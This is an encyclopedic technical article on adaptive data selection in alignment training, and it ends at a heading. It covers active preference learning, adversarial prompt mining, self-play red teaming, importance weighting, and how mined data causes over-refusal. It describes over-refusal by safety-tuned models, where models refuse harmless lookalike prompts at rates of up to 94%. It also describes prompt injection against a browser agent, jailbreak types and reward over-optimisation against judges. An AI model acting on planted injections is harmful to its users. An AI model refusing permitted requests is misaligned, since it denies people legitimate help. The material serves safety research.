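# Failure Modes of Adaptive Data Selection Loops in Alignment Training

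## How a training loop comes to choose its own data

In an adaptive data selection loop, a machine-learning model's current behaviour helps determine which data it trains on next. Developers use these loops in alignment training, where they take a language model that has already learned to predict text and shape which instructions it follows, which requests it declines, and how it answers when people would disagree about the best reply.

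Without an adaptive loop, developers train a model on a dataset fixed in advance. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard form of RLHF, which tunes a model on people's comparisons of answers. The prompts come from a dataset, and the model's answer does not affect which prompt comes next. In an adaptive loop, the model's answers help determine what it trains on next. Developers may collect labels for questions on which the model is uncertain, retrain it on attacks that got through, or drop exercises it always solves. They do this because labels and computing time cost money, and many randomly chosen examples teach a model nothing new. The risk is that the data stops resembling what the model will encounter in use, or comes to fit the rule that selected it, and that each round passes the fault on to the next.

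In each round, a selector (the rule or model that picks, weights or generates the next training examples) supplies inputs to the learner, the model being trained. The learner answers them, a judge (a person, a classifier or a scoring model) labels or scores the answers, and an update changes the learner's parameters. Because the learner has changed, the selector picks differently in the next round.

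Some notation makes this exact. Write $p(x)$ for the target distribution, the mix of inputs $x$ on which the learner should do well, usually the mix that users will send. Write $\theta_t$ for the learner's parameters at round $t$, and $q_t(x)$ for the distribution of inputs that the selector supplies in that round. The loop is then

$$q_t(x) = \text{Select}(x;\, \theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{Update}(\theta_t;\, q_t, \text{judge}).$$

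With a fixed dataset, $q$ is the same in every round, but in an adaptive loop $q_t$ depends on $\theta_t$, and through it on every earlier selection. Developers rarely know $p$, so they use a pool of prompts that they hope resembles it. The usual baseline, "random sampling", means drawing from that pool.

### The training methods inside the loop

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers and a label for the one that a judge preferred. People find it easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer, Lambert notes, and the preferred answer need not even be correct, so long as it beats the other. From many such pairs developers can fit a reward model, a network that gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

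$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of two points means that the judge prefers the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. The learner writes an answer, the reward model scores it (in mathematics or programming an automatic checker can do so), and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pushed far enough, this moves the learner into territory where the reward model had no data and its scores mean little. So developers subtract a penalty for drift:

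$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the learner's probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a frozen reference model, usually the learner as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the learner where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety by preventing collapse to one high-scoring answer. The average is over the training prompts, so once a selector picks those prompts, the penalty restrains drift on $q_t$ and places no direct limit on drift elsewhere in $p$.

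Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The objective above has a known best solution, which is the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the learner's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by the reference model's probability of giving it. Solving that solution for $r$ then gives

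$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y) + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

and the last term cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt. What remains, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(x,y)$, is the learner's implicit reward. DPO trains directly on pairs so that the preferred answer $y_w$ has a higher implicit reward than the rejected answer $y_l$. Each pair enters the update with weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is close to one when the learner confidently ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when it confidently ranks it correctly.

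### Four loops

Active preference selection chooses which pairs of answers a judge should compare. The aim is to save money on labels. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pass in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They draw a large batch of prompts at random, let the current model $\theta_t$ write two answers to each, score the results for expected usefulness, and send only the highest-scoring pairs to a judge (GPT-4, in their case). Then they fine-tune with DPO to get $\theta_{t+1}$, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

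Muldrew and colleagues use two signals of usefulness. The entropy of the model's answers, $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$, is high for prompts on which the model spreads its probability over many different replies. The gap in implicit reward, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$, is high for pairs that the model ranks with confidence. Labels for these pairs can be useful because the DPO weight makes confident mistakes produce the largest updates. But the selector has no way to separate confident mistakes from confident successes until the labels arrive, and a confident success teaches the model almost nothing. The argument that this method beats random sampling therefore depends on the model being wrong fairly often when it is confident, which Muldrew and colleagues expect early in fine-tuning.

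Adversarial prompt mining, a form of adversarial data collection, selects inputs on which the learner fails, which are found by people or another model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes its use in a product. Atlas has an agent that operates a web browser for its user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. OpenAI trained an attacker model to write these injections. The attacker drafts one, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains an updated agent, giving priority to attacks on which the current one fails, and the attacker starts searching for attacks that work on the updated agent. The selection signal is an attack's success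 against the current agent, $\theta_t$. Developers expect this to work better than a random sample of web pages because few ordinary pages contain an attack and even fewer contain one that works. They also want to find weaknesses before outsiders do.

A curriculum sampler changes how often each task comes up according to the learner's recent results. This suits a family of reinforcement-learning methods that sample a group of answers to one prompt and reward each by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. The best known is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If every answer in the group succeeds, or every one fails, all the scores equal the average and the prompt contributes no learning signal. If the learner solves a task nine times in ten, eight independent attempts will all succeed about 43% of the time, and the computation used for those groups is wasted. For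 a pass-or-fail score with success rate $s$, the variance is $s(1-s)$, which peaks at $s = 0.5$, so samplers favour tasks that the learner solves about half the time.

In each pass, the sampler predicts which tasks are near that point, the learner attempts them, and a checker scores the attempts. Both the learner and the sampler's predictions then need updating. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) call this feedback "endogenous" because the choice of tasks changes the learner, which changes which tasks will be useful next. They also warn that selecting tasks for the strongest immediate signal can narrow the range of problems covered.

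Self-play red teaming goes furthest, because a model under training writes the data. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In co-training, an attacker writes adversarial prompts, a defender learns to respond to them safely, and both are updated. Self-play is co-training in which one model plays both roles. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each pass starts from a harmful or harmless seed request. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the seed, either disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious. It then replies as the defender. A classifier judges whether the prompt and the reply were harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. If the reply is harmful or refuses a harmless request, the attacker gains reward and the defender loses the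 same amount. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every game by refusing everything, which would be an extreme form of over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Other designs keep the attacker and defender in separate models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) freezes one model while updating the other and swaps them every few steps. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, trains one attacker against a population of defenders. In all these designs, $q_t$ is whatever the attacker currently writes, and the signal is the judge's verdict on the defender's reply. A stored set of attacks soon becomes less useful because a defender can learn its particular patterns and stay vulnerable to an opponent who changes tactics. An attacker that trains alongside the defender should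 keep the data difficult.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked objectives, for which the judge finds a harmful response. Rates from different papers may not be comparable. Wallace and colleagues, for example, count a case as a success if at least one attempt works, so their rate rises with the number of attempts.

### Three ways for the loop to fail

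In adversary collapse, an attacker's output narrows to a few successful patterns, leaving other weaknesses untested. Suppose an attacker often succeeds by framing a request as a scene in a novel. Training rewards that framing until every attack uses it, and no one learns that the defender also complies with the same request in Welsh. The defender's measured safety may rise even though that weakness remains.

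Distribution distortion is a gap between $q_t$ and $p$ that changes what the learner should conclude. Suppose that nearly every mined prompt containing the word "kill" is a request for violence, while in ordinary use most such messages come from programmers who want to stop a process. A learner that treats the word as a sign of danger fits the mined data well but serves the programmers badly. Lambert reports that chat models of 2023 made this mistake, but he attributes it to developers' training choices and guidelines in general, so his report illustrates the symptom without showing that distribution distortion caused it. A gap between $q_t$ and $p$ is not always harmful, since practising hard examples more often can leave the right answer to each of them unchanged. Whether a particular gap does harm is a question for statistical theory.

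Selector overfitting produces data or behaviour that suits one selector, judge or model version and does not carry over to others. If testers look for questions that one version of a model gets wrong, and that version happens to misread double negatives, they will collect many questions with double negatives. The next version may handle those well and fail on something else. Wallace and colleagues chose a population of defenders so that the attacker would not fit the quirks of a single one.

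One of these failures can lead to another. A collapsed attacker supplies a narrow $q_t$, which misrepresents the attacks a defender will face. Those attacks may also work only against the version of the defender that shaped them.

Selector overfitting resembles two better-known problems. One is over-optimisation, in which a learner exploits flaws in its reward, for example by writing long, confident answers that the reward model scores highly but that serve users no better. This can happen without a selector, even on prompts drawn perfectly from $p$, so freezing the prompts does not cure it. Lambert also distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples, because an over-optimised model does improve at a measure, but one "that was never quite right". In a self-play loop, the judge's verdict also shapes the selection. An attacker can therefore earn reward with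 harmless text that the judge mistakes for harm, and the loop will then supply more of it, so that over-optimisation against the judge is also selector overfitting to that judge.

The other is model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degenerative process in which models trained on text or images from earlier models lose the original distribution, starting with its rare parts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) writes the training mix as $(1-\lambda_t)\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t}$, where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the model's own output and $\lambda_t$ is the share of that output. Chance alone can drive the process, because something with a probability below one in a thousand will on average appear less than once in a thousand samples,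 and what fails to appear is lost to the next generation. An adaptive loop can fail even on purely human text, because the selector causes the failure. But self-play also trains on text that the model wrote, and Xie and Hu list selection bias among the errors that grow over successive rounds, so both mechanisms can act on the same data.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can prove that a selection rule must shift what a learner concludes, or that two models updating against each other are not guaranteed to converge, for every system that meets the proof's assumptions. Whether a language model in training meets them has to be tested empirically.

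A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare attacker and defender to this pair because in both cases one side's gain is the other's loss. GAN experiments allow unusually direct measurement because researchers can build the target distribution themselves and count which parts of it the generator misses. Nobody has a complete list of the attacks that would work on a language model, so these experiments can demonstrate a mechanism of narrowing but not how common it is in red teaming. Classifiers have known correct labels, so researchers can train one copy on selected data and another on random data, then test both on examples from elsewhere.

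Controlled experiments on language models come closer to practice. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, for instance, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt pool, starting model and training budget fixed and vary only the selector and the judge, so they can attribute a difference in results to one or the other. This control limits the scope of their experiments to models of at most seven billion parameters, one active selection method and two sources of data. They leave open whether much larger models would behave the same way.

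Reports from deployed systems describe training at scale but lack controlled comparisons. OpenAI's Atlas update combined a newly trained model with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI describes no comparison model trained on randomly chosen attacks, so the effect of selection cannot be isolated. Lambert observes that the makers of the most complex models have also not published their full training process. Deployment is still the only setting where inputs come from the real target distribution, because users and outside attackers write them and no selector has filtered them.

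## How selection changes what a model learns: statistical theory

A learner in an adaptive loop minimises its average loss on the selected data $q_t$, while its developers want a low average loss on the target distribution $p$. Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the loss that a learner with parameters $\theta$ incurs on input $x$, averaged over the labels that the input could receive. The two averages are

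$$L_p(\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ell_\theta(x), \qquad L_q(\theta)=\sum_x q_t(x)\,\ell_\theta(x).$$

If the selector supplies only inputs that can occur in use, the gap between them is a covariance, taken over $p$:

$$L_q(\theta)-L_p(\theta)=\text{Cov}_p\!\left(\frac{q_t(x)}{p(x)},\;\ell_\theta(x)\right).$$

A selector that seeks out inputs on which the learner does badly makes this covariance positive, so the loss on selected data is higher than the loss in use. The gap usually varies with $\theta$, so training can settle on parameters that suit $q_t$ better than $p$. If the gap were the same for every $\theta$, the same parameters would minimize both losses.

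### Undoing the selection with weights

Developers who know both distributions can remove the bias. Multiplying and dividing by $q_t(x)$ gives

$$L_p(\theta)=\sum_x q_t(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q_t(x)}\,\ell_\theta(x),$$

which is an average over the selected data in which each example counts $w(x)=p(x)/q_t(x)$ times. This is importance weighting. Suppose hard prompts make up 10% of use and have an average loss of 1, while the rest have a loss of 0.1. The true average is 0.19. A selector that draws hard prompts half the time produces an average of 0.55. Weights of 0.2 on the hard prompts and 1.8 on the others bring it back to 0.19.

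The derivation divides by $q_t(x)$, so it needs $q_t(x)>0$ wherever $p(x)>0$. It also needs the ratio $p(x)/q_t(x)$, and Kimura and Hino (2024) note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that estimates of this ratio get much worse as the two distributions move apart. In an alignment loop, $p$ is harder to compute than $q_t$. Anyone running an attacker model can compute the probability it gave to a prompt, but nobody has a formula for the probability that the next user will send that prompt.

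Even exact weights can give unstable estimates in small samples, because an example that the selector rarely picks may have a very large weight. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Another is to replace the denominator of each weight with $(1-\lambda)q_t(x)+\lambda p(x)$, which caps every weight at $1/\lambda$. Both remedies add some bias but make the estimates more stable.

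Using a weight that depends only on $x$ also assumes that selection depended only on $x$. Kimura and Hino write this condition as $P(s=1\mid x,y)=P(s=1\mid x)$, where $s=1$ means the example was selected and $y$ is its label. Adversarial data collection violates it, because whether an example counts as a failure depends on the correct label as well as the input. The weight must then be $p(x,y)/q_t(x,y)$.

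Selecting answers changes the objective too, even when the prompts come straight from $p$. A common recipe samples answers until one is correct and fine-tunes on the correct ones. Let $s(x)$ be the learner's success rate on prompt $x$. Plain reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward maximises the average of $s(x)$. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the recipe instead maximises something close to the average of $\log s(x)$, and GRPO something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{s(x)}$. The plain objective weights the gradient of $s(x)$ equally across prompts. The logarithm gives that gradient fifty times as much weight on a prompt solved 1% of the time as on one solved half the time, and GRPO's function gives it about five times as much. A developer may want that emphasis on hard prompts, but it is a different goal from maximising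 the average success rate.

### Sampling from a finite pool

In practice, a selector usually chooses items to label from a fixed pool without picking the same item twice. Ordinary importance weights fail here because an item already picked cannot be picked again. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that work in this setting.

Take a pool of $N$ items, of which the selector will label $M$, and let $q_m$ be the probability with which it chose its $m$-th item, given the earlier choices. Write $\mathcal{L}_m$ for the loss on that item. Each step yields an estimate of the average loss over the whole pool:

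$$a_m=\frac{\mathcal{L}_m}{N q_m}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m}\mathcal{L}_t.$$

The sum covers the items already labelled, whose losses are known exactly, and the other term estimates the total for everything still unlabelled. Each $a_m$ is unbiased, and so is their plain average, which Farquhar and colleagues call PURE. But PURE gives early draws more weight than late ones, even if the selector chooses at random. Their better estimator, LURE, averages $v_m\mathcal{L}_m$ with

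$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Under random selection, every weight $v_m$ equals 1. If a selector labels 100 items from a pool of 1,000 and picks its first item with ten times the uniform probability, that item gets a weight of about 0.19.

These estimators require every unlabelled item to have a non-zero chance of being selected. If the selector ignores some items altogether, the expected estimate falls short by exactly their contribution to the pool average. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring items has this problem. Turning the scores into probabilities fixes it, as does making a small share of the choices at random. The selector can still favour hard examples. Farquhar and colleagues prove that choosing items in proportion to their loss would make the weighted estimate exactly equal to the pool average, whatever the number of labels, although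 this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the losses in advance.

### Why removing the bias may not improve the model

In linear regression on a toy dataset, the corrected weights let Farquhar and colleagues use only a few labels to recover nearly the same line that they would have fitted to the whole labelled pool. They then trained a neural network of about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias in the estimated loss and also reduced its variance, but networks trained with them did slightly worse on test data than networks trained without them. Variations on the experiment, including one with pictures of clothing, gave similar or slightly worse results.

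Farquhar and colleagues explain this result by two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss understates the loss in use. Selecting hard examples raises the training loss, which offsets some of that error. For the digits, the two errors were similar in size, so correcting for selection left the overfitting error with nothing to offset it. The linear model overfit little, so the correction helped without this drawback. The problem also does not arise when developers use the selected examples only to evaluate a finished model, and Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights usually to help there. Developers could apply them, for example, to an attack success rate measured on mined prompts.

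A second difficulty is that importance weights can lose most of their effect as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weights favouring one class over another by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a marked effect early in training, but it mostly vanished after enough passes over the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same fading. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical explanation for networks that can separate their training data perfectly. The intuition is that weights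 determine which examples a model prioritises when it cannot fit them all, so they matter little once a network can.

How far this carries over to alignment training is unclear. Developers often make only a few passes over preference data and penalise drift from a reference model, which looks more like the early, regularised regime in which Byrd and Lipton did see an effect. *Informed Masking* (2026) offers one direct comparison, from reinforcement learning on diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words. Its sampler masks some words more often than others. One version kept this sampler but added importance weights to restore the original objective. The improvement did not depend on the reweighted objective, so the paper attributes it to the better-posed exercises that both versions shared. In that setting, at least, the benefit of selection could be separated from the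 bias.

### Model classes that cannot fit the truth

Whether the bias does lasting damage depends heavily on whether the learner can represent the true relationship between inputs and labels. A model class is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can do so.

Suppose the truth is $y=x^2$, inputs in use are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The best line for that range is $y=x-\tfrac16$, with a mean squared error of 1/180. Labels at the two ends of the range give the most precise estimate of a line's slope, so a selector that picks the most informative points will label $x=0$ and $x=1$. The learner then fits $y=x$, whose mean squared error in use is 1/30, six times as large. Adding more labels at the two ends doesn't reduce this error. A learner that could fit parabolas would recover the curve exactly with one more point anywhere between them.

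Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, ran a noisy version of this comparison. They generated data from quadratic curves and gave linear, quadratic and cubic learners 100 points each, chosen either at random or for their expected information, over 1,000 simulated experiments. The quadratic and cubic learners reached the same accuracy under both schemes, but got there faster with informative points. The linear learner ended up less accurate with informative points than with random ones, and this gap grew as the misspecification worsened. The gap disappeared when the learners assumed ten times as much noise, because vaguer predictions conflict less with the truth. However, learners that assume more noise also learn less from each observation.

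The same paper has a simulation closer to preference data, in which a learner inferred a simulated person's preferences from repeated choices between a gamble and a sure outcome of nothing. The learner assumed that the person followed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. Informative questions saved time when this assumption was correct, but they led to worse predictions than random questions when the person instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real human choices better.

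Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which is also an assumption about how people choose and cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. There is therefore some reason to expect the same penalty in active preference selection, though neural reward models are far more flexible than any model Sloman and colleagues tested.

Flexibility matters because it brings the learner closer to the well-specified case. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) analyses kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from simple lines to very flexible curves, depending on the choice of kernel function. As data accumulates, unweighted training converges to the best available approximation on the training distribution, and weighted training to the best approximation on the target distribution.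 If the class contains the truth, these are the same function and the weights are unnecessary. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a broad set of well-specified problems, ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal and needs less data than weighted fitting. But flexible classes can still be misspecified, for instance when they contain only smooth functions and the truth has a jump, and Gogolashvili and colleagues show that weights may then be needed.

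Misspecification does not guarantee that selection hurts. Let $f^\star$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best function in the class for the target distribution, and $\hat f$ the function learned. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the squared error in use into

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\bar f-f^\star)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\bar f-f^\star)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

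The first term is the error built into the class, which the data cannot affect. The second is the error from learning the wrong member of the class. The third is positive when these errors point in the same direction and negative when they oppose each other, so unrepresentative data can partly offset a flaw in the class. Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the total, in which the largest value of $p(x)/q_t(x)$ multiplies everything else. As the selector's chance of sampling some region of $p$ goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity and no longer limits the error.

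### Regions that the selector never samples

Active selection can greatly reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with negatives to the left of some unknown point and positives to the right. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs about 20 labels to reach an accuracy that takes a million labels when the points are chosen at random.

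A small change to the data turns this advantage into a disadvantage. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, place the inputs in four groups along the line. From left to right, the first group contains 45% of the data and is negative, the second contains 5% and is positive, the third contains 5% and is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth contains 45% and is positive. The learner must still choose a single cut-off, with negative to the left of it and positive to the right.

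The best cut-off lies just before the second group and misclassifies only the negative half of the third group, which is 2.5% of the data. The learner starts with a few random labels. If it starts with ten, there is about a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, it places its first cut-off around the middle of the line, in the third group, and then selects the input nearest the cut-off for labelling. That input and every later one it selects are also in the third group. Even with unlimited labels, the cut-off settles at the centre of the third group, where it classifies that whole group correctly but misclassifies all of the second, for an error of 5%.

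This is the simplest form of the feedback loop. The learner is confident that the second group is negative, and the selector skips inputs on which the learner is confident, so the learner never receives a label that could correct the mistake. Importance weights cannot correct it either, because there are no labeled examples from the second group to weight.

Random exploration supplies the missing evidence, but the learner must also weight it correctly. If the selector draws a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs at random from $p$, then $q_t(x)\geq\varepsilon p(x)$ everywhere, and no importance weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10\%$ in the four-group example, one label in 200 comes from the second group. Without weights, this is too few to move the cut-off. The best cut-off would get those labels right but about 45% of the training labels wrong, because nearly all the rest lie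 near the centre of the third group. With weights, the error is again 2.5% at the best cut-off and 5% at the current one, so the learner moves.

Dasgupta describes an alternative in which the learner bases its confidence on every cut-off that the labels still allow, instead of on the single best one. When the learner has labels from only the two outer groups, cut-offs on both sides of the second group remain possible. These cut-offs give the second group different labels, so the learner requests a label from it. This works for cut-offs on a line, but nobody can list all the parameter settings of a language model that are compatible with the data, so any practical version has to approximate them.

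Selectors that favor uncertain data can also waste queries where more labels don't help. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example with two clusters of equal size, one with 5% minority labels and the other with 50%. Their own adaptive rule would send ten times as many queries to the second cluster. If that cluster is irreducibly mixed, the learner gains nothing from those labels, while more labels in the first might have removed its errors. An uncertainty-based preference selector would likewise favor pairs of answers on which people simply disagree. The reward-gap rule that Muldrew and colleagues use has the opposite weakness, because it skips pairs that the model scores about equally.

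### Hidden variables and the icy road

A learner can have data from every part of the target distribution, and enough flexibility to fit it, and still learn the wrong decision if the selector changes how common some hidden fact is. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift and analyze it in reinforcement learning.

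Their example is a self-driving car that trains in simulation. Ice is rare on real roads and hard to see. A curriculum sampler that favors challenging situations will include a lot of it, which gives the car good practice at driving on ice. But the car also has to decide how fast to drive when it cannot tell whether there is ice ahead, and if half its training roads were icy, it will drive very slowly even in fine weather.

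Let $z$ be the hidden variable (ice or no ice) and $h$ the history of what the learner has seen and done so far. The value of following policy $\pi$ from that point on, under the real distribution of $z$, is

$$V_p(\pi\mid h)=\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,V(\pi\mid h,z), \qquad p(z\mid h)\propto p(z)\,P(h\mid z).$$

The curriculum replaces $p(z)$ with its own $q(z)$, which gives $V_q$. Jiang and colleagues count the shift as a problem if, for some history $h$,

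$$\arg\max_\pi V_q(\pi\mid h)\neq\arg\max_\pi V_p(\pi\mid h).$$

If the history determines $z$, for instance because the car's sensors have detected the ice, then $p(z\mid h)$ is 1 for one value of $z$ and 0 for the other, whatever the prior frequency, and the same holds under $q$. Only one term of the sum remains, so $V_p$ and $V_q$ agree and the extra practice does no harm. The shift can change the best decision only where $z$ remains uncertain given everything the learner can observe, and even there both distributions may favour the same action.

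The argument assumes that the curriculum never drops a value of $z$. It also does not establish whether a curriculum will make a given value more or less common. In the driving tests by Jiang and colleagues, the car encountered less ice with the uncorrected sampler than with random sampling. Sampling $z$ from its real distribution would avoid the problem but give up the extra practice on ice, so they propose an algorithm, SAMPLR, that keeps the selected situations and computes their consequences as if $z$ had its real frequency.

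### An illustration: learning to refuse from mined prompts

The same reasoning shows how selection can cause over-refusal. As an invented example, suppose a learner cannot tell which dangerous-sounding prompts are harmful and which are harmless. In use, 10% of these prompts are harmful, but in the data mined by an adversarial selector, 60% are. Complying with a harmful request incurs a loss of 3, refusing a harmless one incurs a loss of 1, and correct responses incur no loss.

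If a share $r$ of the prompts is harmful, answering all of them gives an average loss of $3r$ and refusing all of them gives an average loss of $1-r$. Refusing has the lower loss when $3r>1-r$, or when $r$ is above 25%. The harmful share is well above 25% in the mined data and well below it in real use.

| Data | Share harmful | Average cost of answering | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
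| In use | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mined | 60% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Mined, with weights | 10% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A learner that minimises its average loss on the mined data refuses these prompts. In use, refusing gives an average loss of 0.9 per prompt, whereas answering would give 0.3. The weights that correct this are $0.1/0.6=1/6$ for harmful prompts and $0.9/0.4=2.25$ for harmless ones, so they depend on the label. A weight that depended only on the learner's input would be the same for all these prompts, and the harmful share would stay at 60%.

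Real prompts contain further clues, which can lead the learner to the right decision if they are strong enough. Suppose a clue is $k$ times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, and that mining changed only the share of harmful prompts. The odds of harm in use are then $k\times\tfrac19$, and refusing is the better choice once they exceed $\tfrac13$, so the right policy refuses when $k$ is above 3. In the mined data the odds are $k\times\tfrac32$, so the learner refuses whenever $k$ is above $\tfrac29$. It therefore wrongly refuses when $k$ is between $\tfrac29$ and 3. A decisive clue, with $k$ close to zero or very large, leads to the right decision with either set of odds. This is the condition that Jiang and colleagues derived, applied to a single refusal.

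Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, ran an experiment that resembles one pass of such a loop. They took 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, sampled 64 answers to each from a Llama model, and kept the prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the half of these that drew harmful answers most often, paired with its own safe answers. Attack success on a standard test fell from 11.5% to 2.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 20.1% to 1.1% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 80–94%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised these refusals by at most ten percentage points.

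This training set contained no harmless prompts, so it had no examples for a weight of 2.25 to apply to. Gupta and colleagues instead added new data, one harmless lookalike for every harmful prompt. Refusals of lookalikes dropped to between 49% and 73%, and attack success rose by two to three percentage points.

Their comparison with a random half of the same prompts helps to separate the effect of choosing hard prompts from that of training on harmful ones. Without the lookalikes, training on the random half produced almost as much over-refusal as training on the hard half, so most of the over-refusal came from the one-sided mix. With the lookalikes, fewer attacks succeeded after training on the hard half than on the random half (5.1% against 7.9% on the larger model), but over-refusal was 11 to 19 points higher across the two models. Both halves came from prompts that had already succeeded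 against the model at least once, so the experiment has no baseline of unselected attacks.

The choice of harmless training data also matters. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied a fixed safety dataset with no adaptive selection. They argue that a model trained to refuse "help me create a fake testimonial video" also learns to associate refusal with the innocent parts of the request, such as creating a video. They compared adding about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples with adding 248 matched examples, made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful training prompts. A Llama 3 model whose earlier safety training had been removed refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems with the general examples and 1% with the matched ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, switching to the matched examples reduced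 refusals from nearly 100% to 59%, but it also raised attack success on one harmful benchmark from 1.4% to 8%.

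## Why attackers narrow and two-player training can cycle: theory and GAN experiments

A fixed selection rule can distort a learner's training data. If the selector is a model that trains on its own successes, as attackers in safety training usually do, its selection also tends to narrow over time.

Suppose an attacker can choose among several types of attack, such as role-play, a rare language or a forged message from the developer. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of its attempts that use type $i$, and $s_i$ the chance that such an attempt works against the current defender. If the attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, its expected reward is

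$$J(\pi)=\sum_i \pi_i s_i.$$

This is a weighted average of the success rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the attacker reaches that maximum by always using its best attack. If two types tie for best, any split between them gives the same $J$. Covering more weaknesses does not in itself increase $J$.

In GRPO, attempt $i$ in a group, with reward $r_i$, has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

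where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success with a new kind of attack gets the same 1.7 as a success with the attacker's usual one. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ changes how much weight different seed requests receive, but for any single request, repeating the best attack still maximises expected success.

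### How fast an attacker narrows

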